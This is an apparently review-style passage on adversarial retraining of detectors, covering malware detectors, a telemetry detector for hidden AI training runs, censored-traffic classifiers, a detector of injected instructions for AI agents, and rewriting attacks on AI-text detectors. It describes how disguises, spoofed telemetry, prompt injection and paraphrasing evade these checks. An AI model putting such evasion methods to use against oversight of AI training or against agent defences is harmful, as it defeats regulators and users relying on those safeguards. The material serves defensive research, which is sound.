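The main test used EvadeML, an attack that inserts, deletes and swaps objects in real PDFs and checks in a sandbox that the altered files still do harm. A version of SL2013 with only the eight conserved features caught all 100 attacked test files. But on unaltered files it missed 11% of malware at a false-positive rate of 4%, which is too inaccurate for practical use. Some harmless PDFs also contain scripts, so a feature that an attack needs can also appear in harmless files.

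Tong and colleagues therefore keep all the detector's features and use the conserved ones to limit the simulated attacker during retraining. Starting from a malicious vector x_M, the attacker solves

$$\min_x\; f(x)+\lambda\lVert x-x_M\rVert_2^2\qquad\text{subject to } x_i=x_{M,i}\text{ for every } i\in S$$

where f is the detector's score and λ sets the penalty for large changes. Without the constraint, the attacker can lower the score by switching off the very features that make the file dangerous. Retraining on the results may teach the detector that those features don't matter. With the constraint, every simulated evasion keeps them, so the detector can learn to rely on them.

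The table gives the percentage of EvadeML's attacks that each detector caught.

| Detector | No retraining | Retrained on EvadeML | Retrained on feature-space attacks | Same, with conserved features fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16 | 96 | 62 | 87 |
| Hidost | 2 | 98 | 70 | 100 |

Fixing seven or eight features closed most or all of the gap between feature-space training and training on the real attack. Feature-space training with these features fixed also takes much less work per round than training on the real attack, because the simulated attacker doesn't need to build or run any files. The yes-or-no version of PDFRate caught every attack without retraining. For that detector, fixing the features reduced the damage that retraining did to performance on unaltered files at low false-positive rates.

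The detectors retrained on EvadeML did best in this table, but they were tested on the same attack they had trained on. Against MalGAN, a generator that adds features to a malicious vector, they caught nothing in most cases, while the detectors retrained with conserved features caught everything. MalGAN differs from EvadeML mainly in how it chooses changes, since EvadeML can add objects too. But EvadeML takes its additions from a small collection of harmless files, so the detectors retrained on it may have seen only a narrow range of additions, whereas the feature-space attacker used to train the other detectors could add anything outside S. The comparison also favours feature-space training somewhat, because MalGAN's outputs were vectors that nobody turned into real PDFs.

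Some detectors stayed robust even when an attack defeated the conserved features. Tong and colleagues wrote an attack that exploits a fault in how PDFRate's software reads keywords. It got every file past a detector that used only conserved features, but the detector retrained with all its features caught 98% of them. In another test, the attacker put malicious scripts into harmless PDFs at places for which SL2013 and Hidost have no features. The Hidost detector retrained with the constraint caught nearly 20 percentage points more of these files than the one that used only conserved features.

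These detectors had been trained against an attacker who could change any feature except the conserved ones, so they had presumably learned to combine many weak signs of malice. The conserved features seem to have been most useful for making the simulated attacks realistic, rather than as a fallback for detection. These experiments show that the approach can work, but they covered only PDF detectors published between 2012 and 2016, with 100 test files in the main comparison, so they don't establish how often it will work.

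### Real files and feature vectors on Android

In *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (2022), Berger, Dvir and colleagues ran a similar comparison on Android malware, but without conserved features. They retrained each detector either on attacks that alter real apps or on attacks that alter only the feature vector. They used 40 malicious apps for each retraining and 100 others for each test.

Drebin records whether an app contains particular permissions, code calls and network addresses. Berger and colleagues used it with a linear model and with a neural network. Their other detector, MaMaDroid, measures how often calls to one group of functions follow calls to another. The table gives the average percentage of altered apps that each detector caught, across four real-app attacks on each version of Drebin and two on MaMaDroid. One feature-space attack searched for the most useful changes, and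 the other added random noise.

| Detector | No retraining | Retrained on the real-app attack | Retrained on searched changes | Retrained on random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, linear | 58.5 | 88.5 | 67.5 | 65.5 |
| Drebin, neural network | 70.3 | 83.3 | 64.8 | 71.5 |
| MaMaDroid | 0 | 86.5 | 0 | 0 |

Feature-space retraining did not improve MaMaDroid's detection of the real attacks. For one of them, retraining on the attack itself raised detection to 96%, while both feature-space methods left it at zero. The real attacks reorganise an app's code, which shifts many of MaMaDroid's values together. The feature-space attacks changed randomly chosen values independently, so their outputs did not resemble reorganised apps. The simulated attacker's search must therefore reach the combinations of values that real attacks produce, which permission to change any feature does not ensure.

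These figures overstate how well real-app retraining would work against an unknown attacker, because each detector faced the attack it had trained on. Berger and colleagues treat that result as an upper bound. The attackers also knew only which features the detector used, and they didn't adjust to the retrained detector.

Their tests of whether retraining on one attack helps detect another are more useful when the attacker's strategy is unknown. Two of the attacks on Drebin make the same kind of change, hiding an app's permission requests, but one hides all of them and the other hides a random selection. Retraining on either attack raised detection of the other by 42–45 percentage points for the linear model and 19–22 for the neural network, about as much as retraining on the attack being detected.

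The other two attacks disguise parts of the app's code. Retraining the neural network on either of these made it 5–7 points worse at catching hidden permissions than with no retraining. With 100 test apps, some of that loss could be due to chance, but there was no sign of a benefit. The linear model gained between 0 and 33 points. Its largest gains came from retraining on an attack that also writes to the file where apps list their permissions, so the change may not have been entirely new to the detector.

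### Detecting hidden AI training

The best recent case for relying on something the attacker can't change comes from a detector of computer workloads. Some proposals for regulating AI would require developers to report or limit large training runs, so a regulator needs to know when processors are training a model rather than running a finished one (inference) or doing other work. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a detector that reads nine measurements from Nvidia graphics processors once a second, including power draw, temperature and memory use. It doesn't see the model or its data. An attacker evades the detector if it labels a training run as something else.

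The dataset contains 1,404 runs on nine kinds of processor. The detector labelled 98.2% of 30-second stretches correctly, with a false-positive rate of 3.1%. A regulator would need to combine many stretches before acting, because each processor produces 120 stretches an hour and even rare errors add up.

Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari designed disguises aimed at the current detector's weaknesses and then retrained it on them. In two of the rounds, they also gave the detector new features. This produced 20 families of disguise, and the retrained detector caught 100% of the runs from families it was trained on. To test it on unfamiliar families, they left one family at a time out of the training data.

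The average detection rate was 95.2% across the 18 families designed without access to the detector's internals. The detector caught every run from nine of them, but only 80.4% from one family and 59.1% from another. An attacker who knew which disguise worked best would face a 59.1% detection rate. The other two families used knowledge of the fourth-round detector. When the final detector hadn't trained on these two families, it caught 43% and 87% of their runs.

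Leaving out one family is a fairly easy test of novelty, because nearly all the families have close relatives that stayed in the training data. Rahman and Tajdari had also added some of the detector's features in response to the disguises. When the third-round disguises first appeared, the existing detector caught only 48–57% of them. With the new features and training on related disguises, it caught 87–100% of those it hadn't been trained on. The higher figures apply to a defender who has already seen similar disguises.

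The same two researchers designed the detector and all the disguises. They wrote every disguise in one programming framework and ran it on a single machine with at most eight graphics processors. The families left out of training may therefore resemble the training families in ways that another attacker's methods wouldn't. The white-box disguises targeted the fourth-round detector, so their results don't show what an attacker could do after studying the final one. Rahman and Tajdari say more such rounds are needed to find out whether resistance improves in general or an attacker with access to the detector can always evade detection.

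### Why energy is hard to hide

Training a neural network takes more computation than running it on the same data. In the forward pass, the network computes its output. In the backward pass, the program works out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about twice as much computation again. If the forward pass uses energy E, then roughly

$$E_{\text{inference}}\approx E,\qquad E_{\text{training}}\approx E+2E=3E$$

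A job that would use 100 kilowatt-hours as inference would therefore use about 300 as training. The operator can spread the work over more time or do less of it, but can't train the model by this method without the backward pass. Hiding the training among other work also slows it down, because the processor spends most of its time on something else. Rahman and Tajdari expect energy to become more important to the detector as attackers learn to disguise other signs.

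Energy use is close to a conserved feature in the sense of Tong and colleagues, although it is a quantity rather than a yes-or-no property. Like scripts in PDFs, it can also appear in harmless work. The detector has no information about how much data a job has processed, and inference on three times as much data uses about as much energy as training. Rahman and Tajdari found a similar overlap in the ratio of computation to data movement, with 101 of 286 inference and other non-training set-ups falling within the range for training. The detector therefore also has to use patterns over time, which an attacker can change more easily.

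An operator who controls the software could also report false values unless the hardware protects the readings and signs them before sending them to the regulator. Measuring power in more than one place can help. On a desktop computer, a meter at the wall socket showed that some disguises raised power use outside the graphics processor to 180–230 watts, compared with 68–80 watts for ordinary work. The graphics processor's own readings didn't include this extra use.

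### How the findings fit together

The results are more consistent than they appear from the headline figures. Robustness often carries over to a new rule when training has covered a wide range of the available changes. Detectors hardened on REPLICANT did fairly well against APG, and Drebin detectors trained on one way of hiding permissions caught the other. The failure of the EvadeML specialists against MalGAN also fits this pattern if EvadeML had explored only a small part of what it could do. A new capability is a much bigger problem, as the withheld gadgets and the neural network's results on hidden permissions show.

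Conserved features narrow this gap by letting the simulated attacker make as many kinds of changes as possible, so that a change nobody anticipated is still likely to be among them. The telemetry detector is an intermediate case, because most of the unfamiliar disguises it faced resembled familiar ones and none could avoid the energy use of training.

### Where conserved features run out

There may be too few conserved features for a detector to rely on. In the PDF data, 14% of malicious files used no JavaScript, so a feature that one attack needs may be irrelevant to another. Tong and colleagues suggest that links or attachments could serve as conserved features in spam, and certain database commands in attacks on databases. But a scam message can ask for a phone call instead, with no link or attachment. For machine-written text, it is hard to name any feature that a writer must keep, since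 a thorough rewrite can change every word and still serve the same purpose.

Finding them can also take a lot of computation. At the 45 seconds per sandbox run that Dang and colleagues reported, deleting 200 objects one at a time takes two and a half hours for a single PDF, and the defender has to test many. The defender also needs a reliable way to check whether each altered file is still harmful. If the sandbox fails to trigger an attack that still works, the defender will wrongly conclude that the deleted object was essential. Testing one object at a time can't show what happens when an attacker changes several together, and a feature that looks indispensable by itself may have a substitute.

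The detector may be unable to observe the property that the attack needs. The PDF attacks that hid scripts from the detectors kept the scripts in the file, but put them where the detectors had no feature or made the software misread them. Retraining on the old features won't help in this position, so the defender has to measure something new, as the meter at the wall socket did. Where no such measurement exists, the defender has to extend the list of known changes and retrain whenever attackers find a new one.

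## Whether repeated retraining favours the defender, and what it costs

A defender who retrains whenever attackers find a new evasion also gives them a new detector to study. If both sides keep adapting, the evasion rate might keep falling, return to its earlier level after each retraining, or settle somewhere in between. Each round also uses computing resources and may increase false alarms or reduce accuracy, even if attackers soon learn to evade the new detector.

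### Four rounds against a traffic classifier

*NetGuise* follows both sides through four rounds. The detector is a classifier that a censor uses to recognise encrypted internet connections. It can't read their contents, so it uses the sizes, directions and timing of the first 30 packets. To make a blocked connection pass as an allowed one, the evader uses a generator that adds bytes to packets and delays them, increasing the data by at most 30% and the time by at most 50%. The generator can't shrink packets, send them earlier or change their direction.

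The rounds use VANT, a dataset of traffic from virtual private networks. The evader disguises internet calls and C2 traffic (which includes proxies and covert channels) as streaming or chat. Each round works as follows:

1. The evader trains a new generator from scratch, using a stand-in for the current classifier.
2. The generator disguises the test connections, and the researchers record how many get past the current classifier.
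3. The censor labels the disguised connections with their true type and draws a random sample of them, as large as the original training set.
4. The censor trains a new classifier from scratch on the original data plus this sample.

If the original training set has 10,000 connections, each retraining uses 20,000, half of them disguised. The censor samples with replacement, so some disguised connections appear more than once. It drops disguises from earlier rounds, which keeps the size of the training data constant and saves computing. If it kept every sample, the four retrainings would process 140,000 connections in total instead of 80,000. But the bound that Li and colleagues proved for their retraining loop depends on keeping old evasions, and a classifier that no longer trains on them may stop catching them.

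An evasion succeeds here only if the classifier gives the connection the allowed label that the evader chose. The percentages below compare NetGuise's generator with three other methods. BAP adds a pattern of padding and delays that doesn't depend on the connection, Amoeba adjusts its changes using the classifier's outputs, and PANTS-BB combines a stand-in classifier with a solver that keeps the changes within the rules.

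| Method | Before retraining | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAP | 18.4 | 8.2 | 5.5 | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| Amoeba | 60.1 | 28.5 | 20.8 | 17.2 | 15.8 |
| PANTS-BB | 61.5 | 32.8 | 23.5 | 19.4 | 17.8 |
| NetGuise | 82.4 | 62.8 | 52.4 | 46.8 | 43.5 |

Evasion rates fell for every method in every round, even though the evader adapted to the latest classifier before each test. Retraining helped least against the strongest generator, which kept just over half of its original evasion rate, while the others kept 24–29% of theirs. Its rate was 1.3 times that of PANTS-BB at the start and 2.4 times at the end. Its lead over PANTS-BB grew from 20.9 to 30.0 percentage points in the first round, then narrowed to 25.7.

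These rates slightly understate how much traffic gets past the censor, because a call disguised as streaming also gets through if the classifier labels it as chat. If every wrong label counts as a success, the strongest generator's rate fell from 90.2% to 55.5%, but this includes calls mislabelled as C2, which the censor would still block. The true share should therefore lie between the two measures, at 82–90% before retraining and 44–56% after four rounds.

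The generator also had an unrealistic advantage, because it had access to all 30 packets before changing the first one, so *NetGuise* treats these results as an upper bound. In a separate test without retraining, hiding future packets from the generator cut its average evasion rate on VANT from 82.0% to 33.2%. The censor had an advantage too, because each new classifier trained on disguised versions of the same connections used in the next test and may have recognised some of them.

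### What the fall in evasion is worth

The strongest generator's evasion rate fell by 19.6 points in the first round, then by 10.4, 5.6 and 3.3. The last fall was 59% of the one before it, and if that ratio held, the rate would settle at about 39%. But the ratio has been rising, and the rate could go much lower if it keeps rising. Four rounds are too few to tell whether it will.

Li and colleagues' loop ends only when the attacker has no new evasions. By that standard, a loop in which 43.5% of attacks still succeed is far from finished. *NetGuise* suggests that each new classifier learns the most common disguises, and the next generator then finds rarer ones.

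The value of the improvement depends on what happens to the evader after a failed attempt. If attempts are independent and failures have no consequences, the evader needs an average of 1.2 connections per success before retraining and 2.3 after four rounds, which is a minor nuisance for someone who can reconnect. The improvement matters much more if the censor blocks the evader's address after the first failure.

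Retraining may also be the wrong remedy. When the censor's classifier used 50 packets instead of 30, without any retraining on disguised traffic, the evasion rate fell from 82.4% to 43.6%, about as much as after four rounds of retraining. With 100 packets, it fell to 26.1%. The extra packets didn't reduce the classifier's F1 score on undisguised traffic, which was 97.2% with 30 packets, 98.8% with 50 and 97.7% with 100. However, the censor has to wait longer before blocking a connection and keep more data about each one.

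The comparison gives the longer window an advantage, because the generator still changed only the first 30 packets. An attacker who learned of the longer window could disguise later packets too.

The censor could instead use only packet directions, which this evader can't change. That reduced evasion to 2.74%, but the F1 score on undisguised traffic fell to 41.5%. The features the attacker couldn't change weren't enough for an accurate detector, as with the eight conserved features in Tong and colleagues' PDF tests.

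### False alarms

*NetGuise* warns that repeated retraining may increase false positives. To catch rarer disguises, the classifier has to draw its boundary more tightly around allowed traffic, so some real streaming or chat connections may be flagged. The risk is greatest where padding disguises traffic well. In VANT, for example, C2 packets average 218 bytes and streaming packets 685, so padding makes C2 traffic more like real streaming. This warning is based on how the classifier would have to change, not on a measured false-positive rate. But such a side effect is plausible, given that retraining on REPLICANT lowered the mean F1 score on unaltered apps by 5.6 points in the first month of testing.

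When attacks are rare, even a small rise in the false-positive rate can add more false alarms than detections. In a hypothetical example, a detector receives 1,000,000 inputs, of which 1,000 are malicious. Retraining raises its detection rate from 80% to 90% and its false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.5%.

| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught | 800 | 900 |
| Attacks missed | 200 | 100 |
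| False alarms | 999 | 4,995 |
| Share of alarms that are real attacks | 44.5% | 15.3% |

The retrained detector catches 100 more attacks and raises 3,996 more false alarms. If each alarm takes an analyst five minutes to check, the additional false alarms take 333 hours.

More generally, let π be the share of malicious inputs, ΔD the rise in the detection rate and Δf the rise in the false-positive rate. The number of additional false alarms for each additional attack caught is

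$$\frac{(1-\pi)\,\Delta f}{\pi\,\Delta D}=\frac{0.999\times0.004}{0.001\times0.1}\approx 40$$

Retraining is therefore worthwhile only if missing an attack costs more than about 40 times as much as handling a false alarm. On a test set that is half malicious, the same changes in the detection and false-alarm rates would add only one false alarm for every 25 additional attacks caught. A defender who relied on such a test set would badly underestimate how many false alarms retraining adds in use for each additional attack caught.

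Some or all of the improvement in this example could come from a looser threshold, so the defender should compare the two detectors at the same false-positive rate before crediting retraining.

### Choosing how much weight to give attacks

A defender can try to limit these drawbacks by giving altered examples less weight in training. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik, 2026) tests this for AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools. An attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read. The detector scores each sentence using the user's request and the surrounding text, and software removes the flagged sentences before the agent sees them.

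The setting that controls the weight is α, the effective share of attacked examples in training:

$$L=\alpha\,L_{\text{altered}}+(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{original}}$$

With α = 0, the detector trains only on the original examples, which include malicious instructions that nobody has altered to avoid detection. With α = 0.01, altered examples get 1% of the weight, whereas disguised connections made up half of the training data in the traffic experiment.

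One of the two ways Liu and colleagues produce altered examples is a feature-space attack, which changes the 2,048 numbers that represent a malicious sentence to the detector. Half of these numbers describe the sentence alone, and the other half describe how it changes the representation of the request and document together. The attack can change each number by up to a quarter of the average size of the numbers in its half, and training recomputes the changes as the detector improves. The altered numbers may not correspond to any possible sentence.

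In the other method, a language model (DeepSeek-V4-Flash) rewrites each malicious instruction in seven styles, with three versions of each. The rewrites are real text, but they don't change in response to the detector because they are made once, before training starts.

The attack used in the tests is stronger than either training attack. Another language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rewrites the instruction over six iterations and gets feedback after each one on whether the attack worked against the defended agent. Liu and colleagues judge the detector by how many tasks the agent completes when there is no attack and how many attacks achieve their goal, not by its accuracy on separate sentences. A false alarm deletes a harmless sentence, so the agent completes fewer tasks if the detector flags too much.

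The percentages below are for an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Results for two other models were similar. AgentDojo is a set of fairly short tasks. AgentDyn has longer ones, with tools and attack goals that weren't in the detector's training data.

| Altered examples | α | AgentDojo, tasks completed | AgentDojo, attacks succeeding | AgentDyn, tasks completed | AgentDyn, attacks succeeding |
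|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | – | 65.8 | 52.5 | 46.7 | 35.1 |
| None | 0 | 57.6 | 8.0 | 36.7 | 8.6 |
| Feature-space | 0.005 | 57.7 | 6.6 | 26.3 | 8.1 |
| Rewriting | 0.005 | 57.1 | 6.6 | 26.7 | 8.3 |
| Feature-space | 0.01 | 49.4 | 4.2 | 24.7 | 6.9 |
| Rewriting | 0.01 | 50.5 | 3.8 | 26.1 | 6.5 |
| Feature-space | 0.05 | 44.0 | 2.1 | 7.0 | 2.9 |
| Rewriting | 0.05 | 41.7 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
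| Feature-space | 0.1 | 44.0 | 1.9 | 6.7 | 2.4 |
| Rewriting | 0.1 | 24.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 |

Most of the protection comes from having a detector at all. On AgentDojo, an α of 0.005 reduced successful attacks a little further with almost no loss in task completion, but larger values soon caused large losses. Rewriting with α = 0.05 stopped every attack, but the agent completed 41.7% of its tasks instead of 57.6%. On AgentDyn, the agent completed almost no tasks with the same setting.

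Performance may drop more on the longer tasks because the agent reads more text, and each sentence is another chance for a false alarm. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of harmless sentences, a document with 50 such sentences would lose at least one about 40% of the time.

Up to α = 0.01, the two kinds of training gave nearly the same results. That is encouraging for training on feature-space attacks, which did not improve the MaMaDroid malware detector in Berger and colleagues' tests. At higher values, rewriting had a stronger effect on both measures, so the same α doesn't give the same amount of hardening with both methods. Liu and colleagues compare the methods across the whole trade-off between completed tasks and successful attacks, and find that rewriting usually preserves slightly more of the agent's usefulness.

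The AgentDyn figure for α = 0 may be partly luck. Raising the detector's threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 makes it flag fewer sentences, which should help the agent complete more tasks, but the share completed fell from 36.7% to 23.3%. The apparent loss of about ten points between α = 0 and α = 0.005 may therefore be mostly noise. The collapse at α = 0.05 is much too large to be noise.

The best α also varies between kinds of task. On AgentDojo's travel tasks, raising α from 0.005 to 0.01 in feature-space training cut the share of tasks completed from 51.7% to 26.7%, while successful attacks fell only from 3.6% to 3.3%. On its banking tasks, raising α from 0.005 to 0.4 cut successful attacks from 4.7% to 2.4%, while completed tasks fell only from 50.0% to 45.8%. A single α chosen from the average results would be a poor choice for at least one of these uses.

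### What a round costs each side

A round of retraining can require little computing. *NetGuise* trains its generator on a single graphics card, and the trained generator disguises a connection in about 1.1 milliseconds, so 10,000 disguises take about 11 seconds, compared with about 20 minutes for Amoeba. Liu and colleagues retrain only a small network, for three passes over the data. A round for malware requires more computing if the defender has to run every altered file to check that it still works.

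Attackers also need little computing power. *GradEscape* (Meng, Fan and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model with 139 million parameters to rewrite machine-written text so that detectors label it as human-written. During training, the detector receives a blend of possible words, weighted by their probabilities, so that its gradient can reach the rewriting model.

An attacker who can't see inside the detector can send it texts of known origin, use its outputs to train a substitute, and then train the rewriting model against the substitute. With 2,000 queries, Meng and colleagues achieved evasion rates about 90% as high as with full knowledge of the detector. Against two commercial detectors, $10 of queries gave an average evasion rate of 61.7%.

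The attacker makes these queries once and can then rewrite any number of texts. TextFooler, an older attack that searches for replacement words in each text separately, needed 500–700 queries per text in the experiments, so 2,000 queries would be enough to alter only three or four texts.

When the defender retrains, the attacker may have to build a new substitute and train a new rewriting model, which would cost another $10 or so in queries if prices stay similar. Retraining would give the defender a lasting advantage only if it made each new rewriting model much more expensive to train or much less effective. The defender can also raise the attacker's costs directly, for example by limiting how many texts an account can submit.

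Meng and colleagues also propose a defence that leaves the detector unchanged. They trace its weakness to differences in writing style within the training data, which the rewriting model exploits with small changes. An ordinary language model therefore paraphrases every text before it reaches the detector, so that all inputs have a similar style. This reduced the evasion rate to 20%, but the defender has to run a language model on every input, including harmless ones. An attacker who knows about the paraphrasing could also include it when training the next rewriting model.

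### Who moves last

Let G₀ be the first evasion generator and C₀ the original detector. The defender trains C₁ on G₀'s attacks, and the attacker then trains G₁ against C₁. Write E(G, C) for the evasion rate of generator G against detector C. There are two ways to score the first round:

$$E(G_0,C_1)\quad\text{if the defender moves last},\qquad E(G_1,C_1)\quad\text{if the attacker moves last}$$

The evasion rate is usually lower if the defender moves last, because C₁ has just trained on G₀'s attacks. *NetGuise* reports an evasion rate of 43.5% with the attacker moving last. The defender had moved last when Rahman and Tajdari's detector caught every run from the disguise families it had trained on, and when McFadden and colleagues measured an evasion rate of 0.1% against hardened detectors.

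The evasion rate falls when the defender retrains and rises when attackers adapt, so the average depends on how fast each side moves. Suppose a defender retrains every 30 days, and each retraining cuts the evasion rate to 10% until attackers adapt and bring it back to 45%. The average evasion rate is about 22% if attackers take 20 days to adapt and about 43% if they take two. In the second case, the defender would gain more from retraining every few days than from a slightly better detector each month, provided the retraining didn't add too many false alarms.

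How much effort the attacker is allowed in each round matters as much as the order. *NetGuise* lists 20 passes over the training data for its generator. That may be enough against the original classifier but too little against one that has been through four rounds of retraining. If so, part of the fall in evasion is due to an undertrained generator. McFadden and colleagues' generator seems to have had this problem until they gave it more training in later rounds. The attacker in Liu and colleagues' tests had six iterations per instruction, and one with sixty might succeed more often.
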